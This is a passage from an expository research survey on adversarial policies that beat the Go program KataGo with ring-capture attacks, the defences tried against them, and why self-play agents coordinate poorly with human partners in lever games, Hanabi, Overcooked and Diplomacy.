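Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. It learned to win by capturing a large group, which counts under any scoring rules. With 600 visits per move, it had these results against the original, unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
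| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the adversary almost certainly wins more than half its games even at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. They got that estimate by adding up Elo differences between programs that mostly never played each other, but even if 128 is much too low, KataGo is probably still superhuman at 10 million.

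Training the cyclic adversary took a lot of compute, about 2,220 GPU-days. That is 14% of what was used to train the KataGo network it attacked, and more than four times what was used for the first published KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, with a little over half that training, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

An expert player on the team analysed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board, and the group soon looked dead. KataGo's stones surrounded it and joined up on the far side to form a ring. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring. Until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have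 found, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks its network counts some of the ring's liberties more than once, as he explains in a reply to the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone, one layer at a time, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

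This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, because the total never returns to a stone that has already contributed. In a ring, the total can return and count the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties, the count is four after one lap, eight after two and twelve after three. A group with four liberties may be in serious danger, while one with twelve usually has plenty of time. To avoid this mistake, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and training rarely required it to. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and fit within a few layers.

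The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo correctly solves other problems in which one group surrounds another. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his explanation. Editing a position to break the ring usually removes KataGo's error, even when the inner group is still surrounded.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, while the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. The values differed most clearly in a few channels of the 26th layer. This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that it double-counts liberties. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

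For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%. It then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture and long after the ring has become impossible to save. The search probably can't correct the estimate earlier because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network is wrong as long as the ring is on the board. Once the search reaches the capture, the ring is gone from the simulated board and the network evaluates an ordinary position.

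More search helps to some extent. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made a losing move against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the final adversary had trained against deeper searches, and it set traps that took more moves to complete. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move even with a billion visits.

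### Other programs, and a human attacker

The cyclic adversary also won some games against programs it had not been trained against. It beat Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Wang and colleagues expected both programs to be superhuman at the settings used. The adversary's search still used KataGo as its model of the opponent in these games, so its predictions were often wrong.

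These win rates are high for a player as weak as the adversary, which lost to Wang, a weak amateur. In the discussion of the online post, Wang calculates that a player who wins 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the best 250 in the world. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly. The lower win rates therefore probably reflect an attack tuned to KataGo rather than any immunity in the other programs.

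Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then used it without computer help:

1. Build a small group inside the opponent's area and let the program surround it.
2. Loosely surround the program's ring from the outside.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

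Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which means nine free moves at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move as well. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including FineArt, a leading Chinese one.

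The adversary itself plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research group behind the attack, lists Wang's wins against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and against the pass adversary, by more than 250 points each time. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Its search modeled human opponents as KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, since the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

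A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that nontransitive cycles like this one become rarer at high levels of skill.

### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

The online post's author argues that the best programs are not superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat them. On this view, it makes no difference that Pelrine learned the method from a computer, because chess players also prepare with computers and nobody credits the computers with their wins. One commenter was less sure, suggesting that if an attacker found a winning line against the chess player Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful who had really beaten Carlsen.

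On this second view, any imperfect player loses to an opponent who is free to study a fixed copy of it. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, takes a similar position in Lantz's August 2026 interview with him in *go lives*. He says that KataGo is just a very good Go player, and that anyone who hunts for its mistakes will find some, as they would with a human.

Results from ordinary games are strong evidence that the programs were superhuman. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo has been public since 2019 and many strong players use it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

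A match in July 2026 also suggests that the gap is still wide. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 or 18 points. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Morse says that Shin did not use the circular attack, and that the most obvious forms of it no longer work against KataGo. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

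The second view is correct but incomplete. Nobody can compute perfect play on a full-sized board, so every Go program has some losing lines. The view also explains why Pelrine could win repeatedly. A frozen network makes the same mistake every time, whereas a person who lost a large ring would watch for it in the next game.

But this view does not explain why such a weak player can exploit the mistake. The post gives the example of Carlsen, whose games surely contain errors, but exploiting them would probably require another very strong grandmaster. Nobody can test this properly, because nobody can copy Carlsen and play the copy a million times. Still, a professional Go player would not normally overlook the danger to a ring, and no comparable blind spot is known that would let a beginner beat professionals. The same flaw also appears in several separately trained programs, so it is more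 than an accident of one network.

Morse suggests that the ring became famous because people find it easy to understand, and that KataGo probably has many other weaknesses that are harder to describe. That may well be true, but the researchers did not choose the ring for its simplicity. They trained the adversary only to win, and it found a method that people could learn.

The two views are partly about different quantities, KataGo's losses to a perfect player who does not know its particular weaknesses and its losses to an adversary that exploits them. Morse guesses that the perfect player would gain at most about 14 points on KataGo in a game. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six of the cyclic adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, and the smallest margin is 89.5 points. If the adversary played each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096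 visits implies an exploitability of at least about 0.95, on a scale where a program that resigns every game scores 1. In poker, matches against Cepheus similarly failed to reveal large weaknesses in its opponents.

KataGo is therefore superhuman in its usual play, but not against every opponent. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave says that his team has started to write "typically superhuman", and Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

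## Can the weakness in Go programs be trained away?

KataGo misjudged large rings of stones partly because they almost never came up in its training games. In December 2022 its developers began starting some self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy, and KataGo played on against itself from there. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that these made up 0.08% of self-play games at first. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of rings and the developers added those too. The developers had earlier used the same method, called positional adversarial training, to correct KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening.

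The repair worked against the cyclic adversary that had prompted it. FAR AI reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against the repaired network. The adversary soon won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more visits than KataGo needs to beat any human.

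### Three meanings of "robust"

Tseng and colleagues, a team that includes several of the original attackers, then tested three defences more thoroughly. Since every Go program loses to perfect play, they first had to decide what would count as success. They proposed three definitions:

- A program is human-robust if no opponent can lead it into a losing blunder that a person would have avoided. Imagine an observer who knows everything and picks moments for a person of ordinary skill to take over. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better, the program fails the test.
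- Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate, without using more compute per move than the program does.
- Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more.

The second measure, the compute needed to beat the program half the time, never has to exceed the compute used to train the program, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original. Experiments can lower this upper limit but can't establish a minimum, because someone may always find an attack that needs less compute.

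### More positions, and two new attacks

The first defence was KataGo's own adversarial training. By December 2023, KataGo had received about three times as much of this training as the May network, and Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the December network.

One adversary learned an attack that did not involve rings. It arranged its stones so that KataGo would let it capture two stones without compensation. KataGo could normally capture one stone back at once, but here the recapture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The adversary used the extra move to rescue a group that had looked dead. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% of the compute used for KataGo.

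The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under the ban on repetition, and its network receives a list of the moves the ban makes illegal. Even without the ban, the gift would not have helped KataGo. A plausible explanation is that the ban so rarely affects the best move that the network learned to ignore it in this shape.

The other adversary still used rings and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May the gift adversary, which had previously won 91% of games, won none of 200, and the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%.

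Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary against the May 2024 network. It built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Because they started from an existing ring adversary, the new training took only 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had taken. Including the existing adversary's earlier training, the total was 9% of KataGo's. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

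The third adversary also beat older KataGo networks, so the weakness probably predated the patch, and the earlier adversaries had found other ways to win. Training on a few tenths of a percent of ring positions taught KataGo to handle those rings and some similar ones, but evidently not rings in general. The Flying Dagger was easier to fix, presumably because a corner opening has far fewer variations.

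### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only the attacks people already know about. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues had the program play directly against an adversary that kept learning. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and its original attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo until its results against the current adversary level off. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
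2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary to beat the new version.

KataGo quickly learned to defend against each new adversary, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It seldom won every game, though, even against an opponent that played terrible Go. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, because their games were still in its training data.

The adversaries responded by varying the ring. Some put a large group inside it, some a small one, and some moved it towards the centre of the board. A person would find these variations about equally difficult, since capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring works against all of them, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

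The ninth and last adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had an advantage because KataGo was not trained again to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, starting from an early copy of the original attacker saved before it had discovered rings. The new adversary discovered them too, and won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final KataGo.

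The experiment does not show that more rounds would fail. The attacks used almost all the compute, 5,114 GPU-days against 282 for the defences. Several of the middle adversaries never became strong enough to win often when KataGo searched much, so in those rounds KataGo was practising against weak attacks. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits compared with the 2022 network, though the final program was still clearly superhuman.

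### A network that sees the whole board

Wu had suggested that KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties because a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. The third defence tested this by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and combines information from all of them in every layer.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on its own self-play, using 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but at 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. (It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, which nobody had added to its training.)

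The transformer also loses to cyclic attacks. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training against the transformer, a new version won 78% at 65,536 visits. That is a lot of compute for an attack on a program trained with only 563 GPU-days, so we can conclude little from it about training-compute robustness, but it does show that removing the convolutions does not remove the weakness.

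Tseng and colleagues isolated the error on an 11-by-11 board, using a ring position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The transformer's 16 layers should have been plenty for a board that small, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

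The choice of network still seems to matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original adversary's games, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that a defence can look much better against an old attack than against a new one.

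### Is self-play to blame?

Since convolutions are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues mainly suspect self-play. A program that only plays an opponent of equal strength that reasons the same way has little incentive to explore. It can settle on a way of judging groups that works in every game it plays but fails badly on rings. Neither side builds a ring to exploit the error, because neither side's network detects it.

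This is an argument by elimination, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could also be something more general about deep learning. Ju and colleagues' comparison complicates the case against self-play, because both of their networks learned only from a million games between strong human players, yet the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Strong human players rarely fight over large rings either, so the common factor may be a shortage of such positions in the training games. Self-play would then be at fault only because it does not make up the shortage.

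Even that can't fully account for the weakness. After nine rounds of games against ring-building adversaries, KataGo had encountered many rings but still failed to learn a rule that amateurs pick up from a short explanation.

### How much the defences helped

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, and extra search helped it more than before. The table shows the adversaries' win rates at different numbers of visits by the defending program. The last column gives each adversary's total training compute, including what it inherited, as a share of the defending program's.

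| Defending program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 | 65,536 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defence) | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
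| After nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The original attack kept working however much the undefended network searched. But the new adversaries trained against the nine-round program almost stopped winning when it searched with 4,096 visits per move, and the gift attack's success also fell quickly above about 1,000 visits. Search counters the gift attack more easily because the punishment comes within a few moves, whereas an adversary can delay the capture of a ring for a long time.

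As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search each program needs to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The defended programs needed more search than that to beat the strongest adversaries, so searching longer was an inefficient defense against them.

It is less clear that attacks came to need more compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network had used 3,671 GPU-days in total, up from 2,223 for the original adversary. But KataGo's training compute had also nearly doubled, so the attack used about the same share of it. The share rose substantially only against the nine-round defence, where an attack that still worked at high visits used 26%. Even that figure may overstate the difficulty, since it includes the compute for all the earlier adversaries and there may be a way to produce the same attack with less.

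Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand with the original method, tried to repeat the new attacks without a computer's help. The gift trick worked for him against the December 2023 network only when it did not search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. One of the ring attacks took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He then copied the larger ring and won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

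None of the programs was human-robust, because an amateur taking over at the right moment could have saved almost every one of these games.

### Remedies that nobody has fully tested

Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may defend it fully, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 days of computing for each day of training the defence. A faster way of producing varied attacks would therefore help most. Variety matters as much as number, because adversaries tend to keep refining the first trick that works.

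Training against a population of opponents might supply that variety. Policy-space response oracles and AlphaStar's league both do this, and the nine-round experiment was in effect a small version with one exploiter at a time. A larger population could search for several weaknesses at once, but training each member enough to find them would take a lot of compute.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested a related idea in two simpler games, laser tag and car racing. The method keeps a population of opponents and chooses the combinations of opponent and playing field on which the learner falls furthest short. A weakness in these games is probably much easier to find by chance than a ring in Go.

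Tseng and colleagues also suggest trying the method behind DeepNash, which trains a program directly toward an equilibrium, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. Continued learning would remove the attacker's greatest advantage, which is that the program it attacks never changes.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since the attacks described above. Its training page lists larger convolutional networks from May 2024 onwards and the first official release with transformer support in July 2026. Self-play began switching to transformers in late August, and a transformer is now the project's strongest reliably rated network.

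No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against any of these networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had not been trained on ring positions, and the KataGo networks that had been were convolutional. If KataGo's training games still include such positions, the new networks are the first transformers trained on them and may handle rings better than either.

Their high ratings don't show whether training has removed the weakness, because the ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, which have no particular incentive to build rings. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

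## Why do strategies learned in self-play fail with human partners?

KataGo lost to opponents trained to exploit it. In cooperative games, a program that learned through self-play can fail even with a partner who is trying to help.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from separate training runs are interchangeable. Suppose one run finds policies x₁ and y₁ for the first and second players, another finds x₂ and y₂, and the game's value to the first player is v. Against any opponent, x₁ gives the first player at least v on average, and y₂ limits the first player to at most v. The average result of x₁ against y₂ is therefore exactly v, and neither player can gain by changing policy.

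In a cooperative game, two strategies that each work well with their own partners can fail when paired with each other. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but a driver who always keeps left and one who always keeps right will score 0 every time they meet. The choice of side is an arbitrary convention, useful only with a partner who shares it. Self-play tends to settle on some convention because one program controls both sides, but the score does not favor the one that people use.

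A partner's mistakes also lower the program's score, whereas an opponent's raise it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, it chooses the move that could lead to the best joint score, 8 points, and gets 1 when the human replies badly.

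### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. A match earns 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, but because those nine are identical, separate training runs settle on different ones. Two strangers trained this way match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the odd lever. The slightly lower payoff helps strangers coordinate by making that lever distinct. If all ten levers paid 1, they could average no more than 0.1.

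Other-Play is a training method that finds the odd lever. It looks for the policy

π\* = argmax E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy and J is their average score together. The symbol φ stands for a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine identical levers. In practice, the training program scrambles the labels separately for each player. A policy of pulling the third lever then meets a partner who pulls any of the nine with equal probability, and earns 0.11. No relabelling affects the odd lever, so pulling it earns 0.9.

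Hu and colleagues prove that if one player's designer uses Other-Play, the other player's designer can't do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the levers in their game have no meaningful labels. People usually have labels to go by, and if the levers were numbered, many would probably choose number 1.

Other-Play can leave more than one solution even without labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice before they choose again. After a match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Each rule is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will always choose a different lever from a player who switches. Most people would presumably repeat, but Other-Play does not favour repeating over switching.

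The same problem now arises with language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests them in repeated lever games in which all the levers give the same reward. The models name their choices by number, so each player's levers are numbered in a different random order, which stays fixed for the whole game. If the numbering were shared, the models could choose the same lever by favoring the same number, without doing anything to coordinate.

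### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn and one of a limited supply of hint tokens to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends if the players misplay three cards.

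Hints are scarce, so players do better when they give them extra meanings. In self-play these meanings can be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues found a program that hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while a program from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

They measured this failure with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. They trained 12 networks with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The basic method was SAD, an existing form of self-play. One variant also trained the network to predict whether each of its cards was playable or safe to discard.

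| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points and do not show which programs can play with strangers. Other-Play treated the five colours as interchangeable, so a program could no longer give one colour a private meaning. It could still give colour hints in general a private meaning, and one network used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

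Predicting cards helped more than Other-Play, probably because it ties decisions to the actual cards. The last row's advantage over the third depends heavily on one bad network. Without the worst network in each group, the cross-play scores are 21.09 and 22.49.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. Two different people played each deck, one with each program.

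| Partner | Average score with people | Games ended by three mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play program | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play program | 9.15 ± 1.18 | 85% |

The Other-Play program did better than the self-play program on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). But the self-play program came from earlier work and was not one of the networks in the first table, so the two programs may have differed in more than the use of Other-Play.

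That self-play program averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random seed, but less than half that with people. Programs with the same design and training method can develop similar habits that people do not share. A good cross-play score is therefore only weak evidence that a program will work with people, though a poor one is a bad sign.

### Which partners a record score measures

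The highest Hanabi scores now belong to Ataraxos, from the same project as the Stratego program. Sokota and colleagues report averages over 10,000 games for each number of players:

| Players | Score without search | Score with search by every player | Perfect games with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 58% |

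Ataraxos filled every seat in these games, so the scores measure how well it coordinates with itself. Sokota and colleagues report no Hanabi games with people or with separately trained programs. Search could even make Ataraxos play worse with a stranger, because the belief network behind it was trained on Ataraxos's own games, and the search would treat a person's hints as if Ataraxos had given them.

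Testing with people is slow and expensive, and earlier researchers did not release the programs they used in place of human players. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced a shared Hanabi test in which agents partner with programs modelled on human play. Its baselines include methods that use no human data, methods that learn from human data, and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

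### Cooking with strangers

Much of the research with human partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. They have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained a program by reinforcement learning with that network as its partner. For comparison, they trained one program by self-play and another in a population of programs that learned together.

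Sixty people each played with one of the three types of program in all five kitchens. The program trained with the human model scored significantly higher than those trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top pot. If the human filled the bottom one, the program stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually acted as if traffic went in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people moved aside. The program trained with the human model could lead or follow.

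The advantage over self-play programs was smaller with real people than with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits, which the simulated human could not do. A team's score therefore may not show how much the person had to adjust.

### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit without imitating people. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

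1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new program to do as well as possible with all of them.

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and the three versions differ in skill. Because the partners don't adapt, the new program must learn to adapt to them. Fictitious self-play uses past versions in a similar way, but as opponents.

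The researchers recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of partners, earned 10 cents for each dish served, and said which partner they preferred after every two games. Teams with the fictitious co-play program served significantly more dishes than teams with programs trained by self-play, by population training or with an imitation of people (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the program trained with an imitation of people was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

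People clearly preferred the program trained with imitated humans to the one from population training (p = 0.003), although the two served similar numbers of dishes. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

The win over imitation does not show that human data is unnecessary, because more or better data might have reversed the narrow preference. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half the data to train the partner, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded 12 to 17.

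Fictitious co-play can also fail with people who have their own preferences, because its training partners differ in random seed and skill level but all learned to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person wants to cook only tomato soup. The program added onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless.

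### Conventions, or too little practice?

A program may also fail with an unfamiliar partner because in self-play it trains only on situations that its own play produces. If a partner stands somewhere unusual or puts a plate on the wrong counter, the program may respond badly, even if the situation doesn't depend on a shared convention.

Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation was unlikely for their own results. Population training should have exposed programs to more situations, but it did not solve the problem. A planning program, which can calculate what to do from any situation, also did much worse with a simulated human than with itself. The researchers still acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

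Later evidence supports that possibility. *OvercookedV2* (2025) trained programs by self-play from varied starting situations. Their self-play scores rose slightly, their cross-play scores rose sharply, and no pair failed completely. Most of the original kitchens have a straightforward solution and few alternatives, so the paper concludes that Overcooked mainly tests whether programs can handle unfamiliar situations.

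The results of fictitious co-play fit this explanation too. The table shows the average number of dishes served in longer games with simulated partners, with and without the untrained and half-trained versions in the training pool:

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained version only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play programs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained programs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

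Both pools contained the same 32 fully trained programs, and so the same finished conventions. Adding less skilled partners to one pool still more than doubled the score with the imitated human, so much of the method's benefit seems to come from practice with partners that do unexpected things.

But human conventions also matter in Overcooked. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four programs with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Its method, CoMeDi, trains a set of programs with deliberately different conventions, then a final program that can work with them. CoMeDi was the only one of the four to score higher than an expert human partner, though not by a decisive margin (p = 0.045). The people followed several conventions, and CoMeDi did better both because it had learned more than one of them and because it coped better when people departed from them.

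The two explanations call for different remedies. With more varied practice, a program can learn to walk around a person who is in the way, but it can't learn which of nine identical levers a stranger will pull. Hanabi falls between these cases. Card prediction greatly improved cross-play without addressing conventions directly, but programs still gave the same hint opposite meanings.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Its program, CECP, scored significantly higher with people than earlier methods in two of the original kitchens, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Researchers have also begun to use kitchens that offer more real choices. The 40-person study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025)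 includes a kitchen where the partners can make two dishes from different ingredients.

### Diplomacy among seven players

The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, as most human dealings do. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so two players together can overwhelm a third. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

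If nobody wins a game of Diplomacy outright, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres score 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The scores always add up to 1, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a Diplomacy program called DORA by self-play, without human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. DORA's network proposes a few of them, and the program searches for an equilibrium among those. It then tests small changes to good combinations to find better ones the network may have missed.

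DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the company:

- When six copies of DORA played with one program built on human games, that program did extremely badly.
- When one copy of DORA played with six programs built on human games, DORA did poorly.

A weak program would not have beaten the outsider in the first test. Together, the two results suggest that DORA and the human-based programs had settled on different equilibria, each working only when most of the other players follow it. Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee at six-player poker either, but poker players have much less opportunity to cooperate.

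### Staying close to human play

Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helped, but training still led the program away from human habits. The next program, Diplodocus, therefore penalised such departures throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give each player i the modified payoff

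ũ_i = u_i − λ KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the ordinary expected payoff, π_i is the player's policy, and τ_i is a policy that imitates people. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The same kind of penalty pulled Ataraxos towards random play.

With the other players' policies held fixed, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and B 20%, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6:

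| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
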